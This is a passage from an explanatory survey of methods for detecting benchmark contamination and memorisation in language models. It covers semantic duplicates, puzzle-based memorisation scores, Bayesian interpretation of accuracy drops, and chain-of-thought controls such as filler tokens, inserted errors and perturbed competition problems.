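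Accuracy rose by up to 22 points, with similar gains on the seen and unseen halves. The model can't have memorised the answers to the unseen problems, so it must have learned something about how to solve problems of this type. Testing it on paraphrases or fresh MuSR problems therefore wouldn't reveal that contamination had raised its score.

The researchers call a gain "shallow generalization" if it extends to the rest of a benchmark but not to related benchmarks. They use control benchmarks to identify it. If a model has improved at reasoning in general, its score on the controls should rise too.

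A control only works if the model scores well above chance on it. Guessing gives about 24% on TrueDetective, and Olmo 3 scored only 28%. If general improvement raised the log-odds of knowing an answer by 1 on every benchmark, then by the earlier formula for guessing, a score of 28% would rise by about 6 points and a score of 60% by about 18. Each TrueDetective score has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so a 6-point rise could easily go unnoticed. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend choosing controls on which the model does well.

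The control for MBPP was HumanEval, another set of programming tasks. After training on semantic duplicates of MBPP, Olmo 3's HumanEval score rose from 55.3% to 67.0%. This gain was larger than on MBPP itself, where the score rose from 46.4% to about 54% on both halves. The training may really have improved the model's programming, or some of the MBPP duplicates may also have been close to HumanEval tasks. A rise in the control score therefore makes shallow generalization less likely but doesn't rule out contamination.

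Training on exact copies of MBPP tasks gave a very different result, with accuracy of 63.0% on the seen half and 48.8% on the unseen half. A gap like this suggests that the model memorised particular tasks. Training on semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic logic puzzles barely helped, and one heavily altered kind of duplicate lowered accuracy from 36.9% to about 28%.

The MuSR gains were smaller at a more realistic level of contamination. From their search of the training data, the researchers estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate a given MBPP task. They therefore fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples that included four semantic duplicates of each MuSR problem in the seen half. After ten passes, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than models trained on clean examples.

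For Olmo 3, part of this gap arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes. The duplicates also made up 5% of all examples, which is realistic only for a benchmark like MBPP, where nearly every question has duplicates in the training data.

### A memorisation score for logic puzzles

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, tried to use the effect of small changes to measure memorisation. They used knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ana says, "Ben is a knave", and Ben says, "We are both knaves". Ben can't be a knight, because his statement would then be a lie. So he is a knave, his statement is false, and Ana must be a knight. If we change Ben's statement to "At least one of us is a knave", Ben is the knight and Ana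 is the knave.

Their memorisation score is

score = accuracy × share of solved puzzles that the model fails after a small change

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and then fails the changed versions of 45 of those 90, it scores 0.90 × 0.50 = 45%.

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, usually on 1,000 puzzles at a time. Accuracy on the training puzzles with eight people reached about 50%, far above the 1 in 256 expected from random guessing. Changing the logic of a statement gave higher memorisation scores than changing the names or the order of the statements, so the models often still solved memorised puzzles when only the language changed.

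When the researchers redefined knights as liars, which kept the logic the same, Llama 3 8B failed nearly every puzzle and its memorisation score rose to about 80%. They suggest that the model kept assuming, as usual, that knights are honest. A high score can therefore come from a habit that has little to do with memorising the puzzles.

The score is hard to interpret when accuracy is low, because it can never be higher than the accuracy. These invented models show the problem:

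| Accuracy | Solved puzzles failed after the change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |

The last two models have the same score, but one solves most puzzles reliably, while the other solves few and fails almost all of those when they are changed slightly. Xie and colleagues warn that a low score is a sign of reasoning only if accuracy is separately shown to be high.

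A model can also get a fairly high score without memorising anything. Two-person puzzles have four possible answers, so a model that guesses blindly gets 25% of them right and fails 75% of those when they change, for a score of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%. A model that uses a sound method but gets a random fifth of puzzles wrong would score 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. We can therefore interpret a model's score only by comparing it with the same model's score on puzzles it never trained on. In the study, the fine-tuned models were generally more accurate on training puzzles than on new ones, but when the puzzles they had solved were changed, they failed a larger share of the training ones. This is good evidence that they memorised some solutions.

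The models also learned to reason. GPT-4o mini could solve almost none of the eight-person puzzles at first, but solved 52% of new ones after training on 10,000 puzzles paired only with their answers. Llama 3 8B improved even after training on answers that were all at least partly wrong, which memorisation can't explain.

As training continued, the memorisation score rose even though the share of solved puzzles that failed after a change fell. The score is accuracy multiplied by that share, and accuracy was rising. If accuracy goes from 40% to 95% and the share of failures falls from 70% to 45%, the score rises from 28% to about 43%. The model is memorising more puzzles and becoming more reliable at the same time, so it is better to report accuracy and the share of failures separately.

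*Logic-RL* (2025) used the score more informatively by plotting it against accuracy on new puzzles. Fine-tuning a model on its own shortest correct answers raised the score quickly but barely improved accuracy on new puzzles. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, improved that accuracy more and raised the score little or not at all.

The same subtraction can be interpreted differently. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) takes a model's ordinary accuracy, subtracts the share of questions it answers correctly in every one of several trials with altered answer choices, and treats the difference as a sign of guessing. But inconsistent answers can also come from slips or memorisation, and the difference alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

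### How much a drop should change your mind

Suppose experiments with planted questions showed that 70% of contaminated models and 40% of clean models lose accuracy when the questions are reworded. (These rates are invented.) You think there is a 50% chance that a new model is contaminated, and then you see its score drop. Of 100 such models, 35 of the 50 contaminated ones and 20 of the 50 clean ones would show a drop, so the chance that this model is contaminated is 35/55, or 64%. If its score had not dropped, the chance would be 15/45, or 33%.

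The result also depends on what you believed before the test:

| Chance of contamination before the test | After a drop | After no drop |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 5% |
| 50% | 64% | 33% |
| 80% | 88% | 67% |

A drop multiplies the odds of contamination by 1.75, which is fairly weak evidence. It could even be slight evidence against some kinds of contamination, because a model trained on many paraphrases of the questions may be less sensitive to wording than a clean one. If 30% of such models show a drop, compared with 40% of clean models, a drop lowers the probability of this kind of contamination from 50% to 43%.

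Estimating these rates precisely would require training many models, which takes a lot of computing time. If 7 of 10 contaminated models showed a drop, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Training one 8-billion-parameter Hubble model on 100 billion tokens took about 7,600 GPU-hours, so ten contaminated and ten clean models would take about 152,000 GPU-hours. Twenty 1-billion-parameter models would take only about 22,600 GPU-hours, but they memorise less, so their rates might not apply to larger models.

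Drops on several benchmarks can together provide stronger evidence of contamination, but only if the drops are independent. Two independent drops would raise a 50% chance of contamination to 75%. If the same paraphrasing program made both sets of questions harder, the second drop would add much less evidence.

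## Controls for models that reason step by step

A model that writes a chain of thought can undo the effect of rewording before it answers. Asked when the author of *Frankenstein* was born, it may first name the bridge entity, Mary Shelley, and then it only has to answer the direct question. It can also restate a paraphrased problem in more familiar terms or recite a stored solution. A model that has memorised "3 boxes of 6 make 18, and 14 plus 18 is 32" can write those steps, which look just like a calculation, in response to any paraphrase of Nadia's pencil problem.

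All three routes lead to the right answer, so a small drop in accuracy is consistent with any of them. Researchers have to vary the reasoning as well as the wording to tell the routes apart.

### The four-cell design

In the basic design, a model answers both the original and the reworded questions, once in the answer-at-once condition and once with reasoning. Suppose it gets these scores on 500 four-option questions:

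| Condition | Original | Reworded | Drop | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 27% | 26% | 1 point | 50% |
| With reasoning | 88% | 84% | 4 points | 94% |

The model scored 27% when it answered at once. Chance is 25%, so losing all its knowledge would have lowered that score by only 2 points. The 95% interval runs from about 23% to 31%, so the model may not have known any of the answers. Its apparent stability is a floor effect, so it doesn't show that the model is robust when it answers at once or that reasoning makes it more fragile.

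The two drops can't be compared directly either. With reasoning, the model lost more in both percentage points and log-odds (0.33 against 0.05), but it kept a much larger share of its above-chance score. However, the 50% share it kept without reasoning is unreliable because its accuracy was so close to chance.

The design works better with questions that the model can often answer without reasoning first. Suppose that when a model answers immediately, its accuracy falls from 60% on open questions to 20% on template variants, but when it reasons, its accuracy falls only from 90% to 88%. If the new numbers are no harder to calculate with, the model has probably memorised many of the original answers and also has a method that works on new cases. Testing only with reasoning would have missed the 40-point drop.

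In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on OLMo 2 13B. They made unusual versions of several tasks, such as formulas with larger numbers, decimals or binary, and a counting task with longer lists.

| Task and condition | Usual version | Unusual version | Points lost | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
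| Formulas, at once | 33.3% | 11.3% | 22.0 | 34% |
| Formulas, with reasoning | 89.8% | 39.3% | 50.5 | 44% |
| Counting, at once | 40.5% | 21.4% | 19.1 | 53% |
| Counting, with reasoning | 43.1% | 19.2% | 23.9 | 45% |

Li and colleagues concluded that reasoning widens the gap because it makes the model rely more on memorised patterns. For formulas, whether the gap widens depends on whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of the starting score. The model started at only 33 points when it answered at once, so it had fewer points to lose, but it lost a larger share of them. In counting, reasoning gave the higher score on the usual version and the lower score on the unusual one, so the loss was larger with reasoning on either measure, but the two conditions never differed by more than 3 points. The unusual versions were also harder, which could lower scores without any reliance on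 memorisation. Binary arithmetic, for example, would lower the scores of most people, who haven't memorised GSM8K.

Reasoning can also interfere with recall. When the task was to capitalise book titles, the model scored 87.5% when it answered immediately and 26.7% when it reasoned first.

### Filler text

A chain of thought gives a model both extra computation before it answers and intermediate results it can use. To separate these effects, researchers replace the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length, such as a row of dots. If filler works almost as well as reasoning on the original questions but much worse than reasoning on matched new ones, the model is more likely to be recalling the original answers.

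In an early test of filler text, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced a 175-billion-parameter model's reasoning with dots on eight multiple-choice tasks and found no gain in accuracy (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*). *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported the same result for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, but noted that larger models might behave differently.

Some newer models answer more accurately when filler text is added to the prompt, even if they must answer at once. According to the blog post *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's answer-at-once score on fairly easy competition problems from 45% to 51%. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2's score on an addition task from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which suggests that the model uses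 the extra text to work on the problem. A good score with filler is therefore no longer much evidence that the model memorized the answer, because it may have worked the answer out without writing any steps.

The kind of filler also matters. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 17 kinds on Qwen3-235B. In one four-digit multiplication test, the model scored 90.6% when it answered immediately, slightly more with Fibonacci numbers as filler, and close to 0% with lists of animals or colours. A researcher who had tried only colours would have concluded that the model couldn't multiply without written steps. On a harder arithmetic task, the model scored near 0% with or without filler, so the control had its own floor effect.

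Filler can raise scores even on mostly factual questions. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on MMLU and ARC, mainly in smaller models. Some of the gain may come from a change in how the models respond to the prompt, so it helps to try several kinds of filler and check that the answers remain readable.

### Equal token budgets

A reworded question may lead a model to write a longer chain of thought, and the extra work can hide a drop. Giving both versions the same limited number of tokens prevents this. Nwadike and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy at several budgets and reporting the average. These invented scores show what the method can reveal:

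| Token budget | Original questions | Template variants |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 45% |
| 500 | 86% | 74% |
| 2,000 | 90% | 88% |
| Average | 85% | 69% |

At 2,000 tokens, accuracy is only 2 points lower on the variants, but the model needs far less reasoning for the original questions. This pattern suggests recall if the variants are equally hard. If the variants have larger numbers, the model may simply need more tokens for the calculations. A tight token budget can also produce more empty answers.

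More reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model less dependent on familiar content. Tighidet and colleagues replaced the names and numbers in Wikipedia texts and tested GPT-OSS-20B on both versions at three levels of reasoning effort. The gap between real and altered texts was 3.1 points at low effort and about 4.4 at medium and high effort, and the differences between these gaps were not significant.

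They also compared two versions of OLMo 3 7B, one trained to reason at length and one not. The reasoning version was more accurate on both kinds of text, but the gap between its two scores was 2.4 points larger. They summarised this as higher accuracy without higher robustness, but their detailed results suggest a different reading, because the larger gap came from questions that the text didn't answer, where the right response was to decline. Altering the text lowered the reasoning version's accuracy on these questions by 5.5 points and raised the other version's by 4.2. The versions lost about the same on questions whose answers had changed (8.1 and 7.8 points), and the reasoning version lost less on those whose answers had not (3.2 against 6.0).

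### Cutting the reasoning short

Another control is to cut off a finished chain of thought after a certain sentence and ask the model for the answer. If the model answers the original questions correctly after one sentence but needs most of the steps on matched new ones, it may be recalling the original answers.

When Lanham and colleagues did this, the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on the two parts of ARC and on OpenBookQA, and more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. The model scored 96% on the easier part of ARC with or without reasoning. Any model that knew the science would do the same, so these results don't show that it had memorised ARC.

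Early answers can also come from calculation. In a separate test on sums of 2 to 16 random numbers, larger models were more likely to give the same answer with and without reasoning, and they could hardly have memorised sums of 16 random numbers.

Reasoning steps can change many of a model's answers while barely changing its accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, but cutting the reasoning short changed more answers than on any other task except AQuA. Accuracy changed little because reasoning made nearly as many answers wrong as it corrected.

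### Inserting an error

Researchers can also put a mistake into one step, keeping the question and the earlier steps fixed, and let the model continue. If the model still gives the right answer without correcting the mistake, the answer probably didn't come from the written steps and may have come from memory.

Lanham and colleagues gave a model a multiple-choice question in which 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The correct answer is 7.2% of the population. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. In this case the steps clearly affected the answer.

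Modern reasoning models often detect mistakes inserted into their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted wrong steps, invented facts, random characters and unrelated text at five points in each chain of reasoning from nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They sampled eight continuations each time. The models usually still reached the right answer, often after writing something like "wait" or "let me check". Recovery could more than triple the length of the reasoning.

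A right answer after an inserted error can be a sign of good reasoning if the model corrected the mistake, and someone has to read the continuation to check. Memory may also have helped with the correction, because the mathematics problems came from public competitions and a model that had memorized an answer could use it to detect a step that leads to a different one. Repeating the experiment on new problems would show how much recovery depends on memorized answers.

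The choice of questions also affects the results. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had solved, and *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) keeps only correctly answered samples, which it calls standard practice. Some of these answers would change anyway, as happens when researchers retest only the questions a model got right. Researchers can measure how many by letting the model continue from the same point with nothing altered. Harmless additions are another useful baseline. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) includes superfluous steps among its five kinds of disturbance, which also include arithmetic errors and skipped steps.

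### Paraphrasing the reasoning

One control is to reword the steps a model has written so far without changing their content. If the model is reciting a solution word for word, this may break the recitation. A large drop in accuracy on the original questions, with no drop on matched new ones, would be evidence of recall.

Lanham and colleagues had a second model paraphrase a model's reasoning without seeing the question, and accuracy hardly changed. In the newer models that von Recum and colleagues tested, paraphrasing lowered accuracy. The paraphrases were smoother than the originals and left out remarks such as "let me see". The models then wrote less and checked their work less. A drop in accuracy after paraphrasing may therefore come from a more confident style. To test for this, researchers could paraphrase the steps but keep every expression of doubt.

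A model can also pass this test from memory, by picking up a stored solution from any wording of its first half.

### Repeated samples

A single chain of thought may be unrepresentative, so researchers can sample several for the same prompt. If a model writes nearly the same correct solution every time for an original question, but its solutions to the variants are more varied and less accurate, it may be reciting a memorized solution to the original. But people also solve routine problems the same way each time, so consistency alone isn't evidence of memorization.

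As with repeated wordings, the pass rate depends heavily on the rule for passing. Von Recum and colleagues mainly counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of eight continuations were right. A model that was right 75% of the time on every problem would pass about 89% of problems by this rule. It would pass 10% if all eight had to be right, and almost 100% if one was enough.

### Leftover numbers

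The most direct check is whether the steps use the new quantities. If a model solving Omar's pencil problem writes that 3 boxes of 6 make 18, it is using numbers from Nadia's problem, and those most likely came from memory. The check needs no second condition, though a program that runs it has to ignore numbers that appear in both problems.

If a model's reasoning uses numbers from the original problem that the new version changed, that is strong evidence of recall. The absence of such numbers is only weak evidence against recall, because the model may have memorised the method and filled in the new values. It may also copy the new numbers correctly but still assume a condition that only the original problem had.

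### Completing a question from its opening words

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether models had memorized benchmark questions, by giving them the first part of a problem and checking whether they could write the rest. One problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B continued with the exact missing words, which ask when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then solved the problem. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question.

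Reasoning can't usually recover the missing half of a question, so an exact match is good evidence of memory. Wu and colleagues found these rates of exact completion:

| Benchmark and share of the problem shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 80% | 65.8% | 17.8% |
| MATH-500, 60% | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500, 40% | 39.2% | 0.6% |
| LiveMathBench, 80% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| LiveMathBench, 60% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

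LiveMathBench's problems were newly released, so they provide a baseline for how often the models can complete problems they haven't seen. Given the first 80% of each problem's text, both models completed 5% of the problems, probably because some endings are easy to guess. Given 60%, neither completed any, but on MATH-500 Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed far more problems than Llama. Qwen also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly from 60% of the text, compared with 2.4% for Llama.

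These results show that the model had memorised much of MATH-500. They don't show how many points memorisation added to its score, because it might have solved many of those problems anyway. A low completion rate doesn't prove that the training data was clean, as the experiment with translated questions showed for a similar test.

To connect the two kinds of evidence, one could reword all 500 problems and compare the drop in accuracy on the 273 that the model could complete from 60% of the text with the drop on the other 227. If remembering the questions helps the model, its accuracy should fall more on the first group. The groups may also differ in difficulty, so a control model that could complete none of the problems should answer both groups too.

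In earlier work, training with random rewards had improved Qwen's mathematics scores, a strange result that led Wu and colleagues to investigate contamination. They reproduced Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but Llama gained little or nothing. They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and on these only correct rewards gave steady improvement. They concluded that the random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers.

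This explanation is plausible, but the new problems are long calculations with answers such as 8586.00036544592, while MATH-500 mostly tests other skills. The chat template, a standard layout for conversations, also lowered the untrained Qwen model's score, so much of the original gain only brought the model back to what it could already score without the template.

### Tracing single tokens to the training data

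Li and colleagues looked for memorised steps in the reasoning. For each token, they took the model's 20 most probable candidates and measured how strongly their probabilities correlated with how often they followed the same preceding words in the training data. A high correlation counts as "local" memorisation. Two similar scores are based on how often the candidates appear in the training data alongside important words from the prompt or from earlier in the answer.

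In one example, the model miscounted a list of fruit and described "pitanga" as "appearing 5 times". The wrong token, 5, had a local score of 0.81, and "appearing 5" is a common phrase in the training data. This suggests the model wrote a familiar phrase instead of using its count.

The scores help to locate errors. In faulty steps, the highest-scoring token was wrong 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a randomly chosen token. The scores are less useful for deciding whether a model has memorised a solution. For example, "3 × 3 = 9" is common in training data because it is true, and a model that calculates correctly will also give it a high probability.

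The paper's claim that local memorisation drives up to 67% of wrong tokens is based on the share of wrong tokens for which the local score was the highest of the three. One score has to be highest even if all are low, so the figure doesn't mean that memorisation caused 67% of the errors. The method also requires searchable training data, which is available for few models.

### Changes that make the original method fail

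A template variant can't expose a memorised method, because the method still works. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, therefore made two new versions of 279 of the hardest competition problems in MATH. A simple change kept the original method valid. A hard change altered only a few words but required a different and more difficult method. Both changed the answer. Twelve doctoral students wrote the new versions, and a second person checked each one. These are four of the 18 models' results, all with reasoning:

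| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

Huang and colleagues found cases where models applied the original problem's method to a modified version. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three are picked in order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second person must therefore be in the middle, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated this condition as equivalent to the original one and answered 1/12.

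In 20 further attempts at the problem, Claude was right half the time, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind, so the same failure can appear in some samples and not others. From 20 inspected errors, Huang and colleagues estimated that memorisation caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's. With so few cases, the true shares could be from 22% to 61% for o1-mini and from 11% to 47% for Claude.

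Such errors may not come from memory, since someone who had never seen the original problem might also overlook the effect of the order. Plain recitation seems to have been rare. Answers that matched the original problem's answer made up less than 10% of the errors for all but three models, and inspection showed that even these usually came from misreading the changed condition.

Most of the drop in accuracy on the hard versions could be due to difficulty. Huang and colleagues say these problems are harder, as does *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025). A student who fully understands the original method may not know the one the new version requires.

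Their own data provide a partial check, because 164 of the problems came from MATH's training split, which developers are free to train on, and 115 from its test split. Averaging their published scores over the 18 models gives these drops:

| Source of the problem | Drop after a simple change | Drop after a hard change |
|---|---|---|
| Training split | 4.2 points | 21.0 points |
| Test split | 0.1 points | 18.2 points |

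The fall on the hard versions is only slightly larger for the training split than for the test split. It should be much larger if memorisation of the problems caused most of the fall, though the test split may not be entirely unseen, since MATH-500 comes from it. The simple changes give clearer evidence of memorisation, because they keep the difficulty about the same and lower the average score only on the training split.

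MetaMath 13B is an extreme case. After a simple change, its accuracy fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on training-split problems but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on test-split problems. Without this model, the average drop after a simple change is 3.0 points on training-split problems and 0.3 points on test-split problems, so the difference between the splits isn't entirely due to MetaMath 13B.

A stronger answer to the difficulty objection is to write a matched problem for each hard version, one that needs the same method but doesn't resemble any known problem. Suppose a model scores 95% on the originals, 78% on the hard versions and 79% on the matched problems. Difficulty then explains almost the whole fall. If the model scores 88% on the matched problems instead, about 10 points of the fall come from the hard versions' resemblance to the originals. For this comparison to work, people should find the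 hard versions and the matched problems about equally hard.

Researchers can also put the original problem in the prompt to make sure the model can use it. When Huang and colleagues showed models the original problem with its solution, the models solved some hard versions they had failed before but failed others they had previously solved. The net gain was under 5 points for most models. This shows that a familiar solution can mislead a model, although a worked example in the prompt is a much stronger cue than one recalled from training.

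### Judging the steps as well as the answer

Nwadike and colleagues argue that a claim about reasoning needs evidence about the process, since retrieval, shortcuts and multi-step computation can all produce the same answer. They prefer written steps to internal measurements because outsiders usually can't access the internals of commercial models. They propose three levels of evidence, from lowest to highest: final answers alone, answers with untested written steps, and answers with written steps that have been checked for correctness.

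Two scores measure the correctness of a model's reasoning steps. The step validity rate is the share of correct steps in each solution, averaged over solutions. The verified solution rate is the share of solutions in which every step is correct. If one four-step solution is entirely correct and another has one wrong step, the rates are 87.5% and 50%. The verified solution rate falls quickly as solutions get longer. If each step has an independent 98% chance of being correct, only about 67% of 20-step solutions will be entirely correct.

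The main objection is that a model's written steps may not be faithful, meaning that they may not reflect how it reached its answer. Lanham and colleagues cite earlier work in which examples in the prompt biased a model towards certain answers, and the model explained its answers without mentioning the bias. They also note that they could not independently observe the model's real reasoning, so they could rule out some explanations but not confirm that the steps were faithful.

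Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a model can leave an influence out of its written steps and still depend on those steps. For example, a hint may lead it to write an argument for option B, which may then lead it to choose B. In one of their tests, they replace the whole chain with three dots and count the chain as faithful if the answer changes. A changed answer shows that the model depended on the text, but the text may still not give the real reasons. The test can also miss this dependence in current models, because a model that can work without written steps may keep its answer even if it normally relies on them.

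Nwadike and colleagues accept that written steps are imperfect evidence and want researchers to measure faithfulness instead of assuming it. They propose changing an important step and checking whether the answer changes as expected. But a model that notices and corrects the altered step would score badly on this measure, while von Recum and colleagues would call the same behaviour robust. A report should therefore give the share of errors that the model corrected openly, the share that it followed, and the share that it ignored while still giving the right answer, since only the last suggests that the steps didn't matter.

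Steps that are correct and faithful can still come from memory. A model that recites "3 boxes of 6 make 18, and 14 plus 18 is 32" and then takes its answer from the last step would pass both checks. Nwadike and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include a generator of new problems and keep some of its settings private. The checks are much more informative on new problems because the model can't have memorised their solutions, although it may still have memorised the method.
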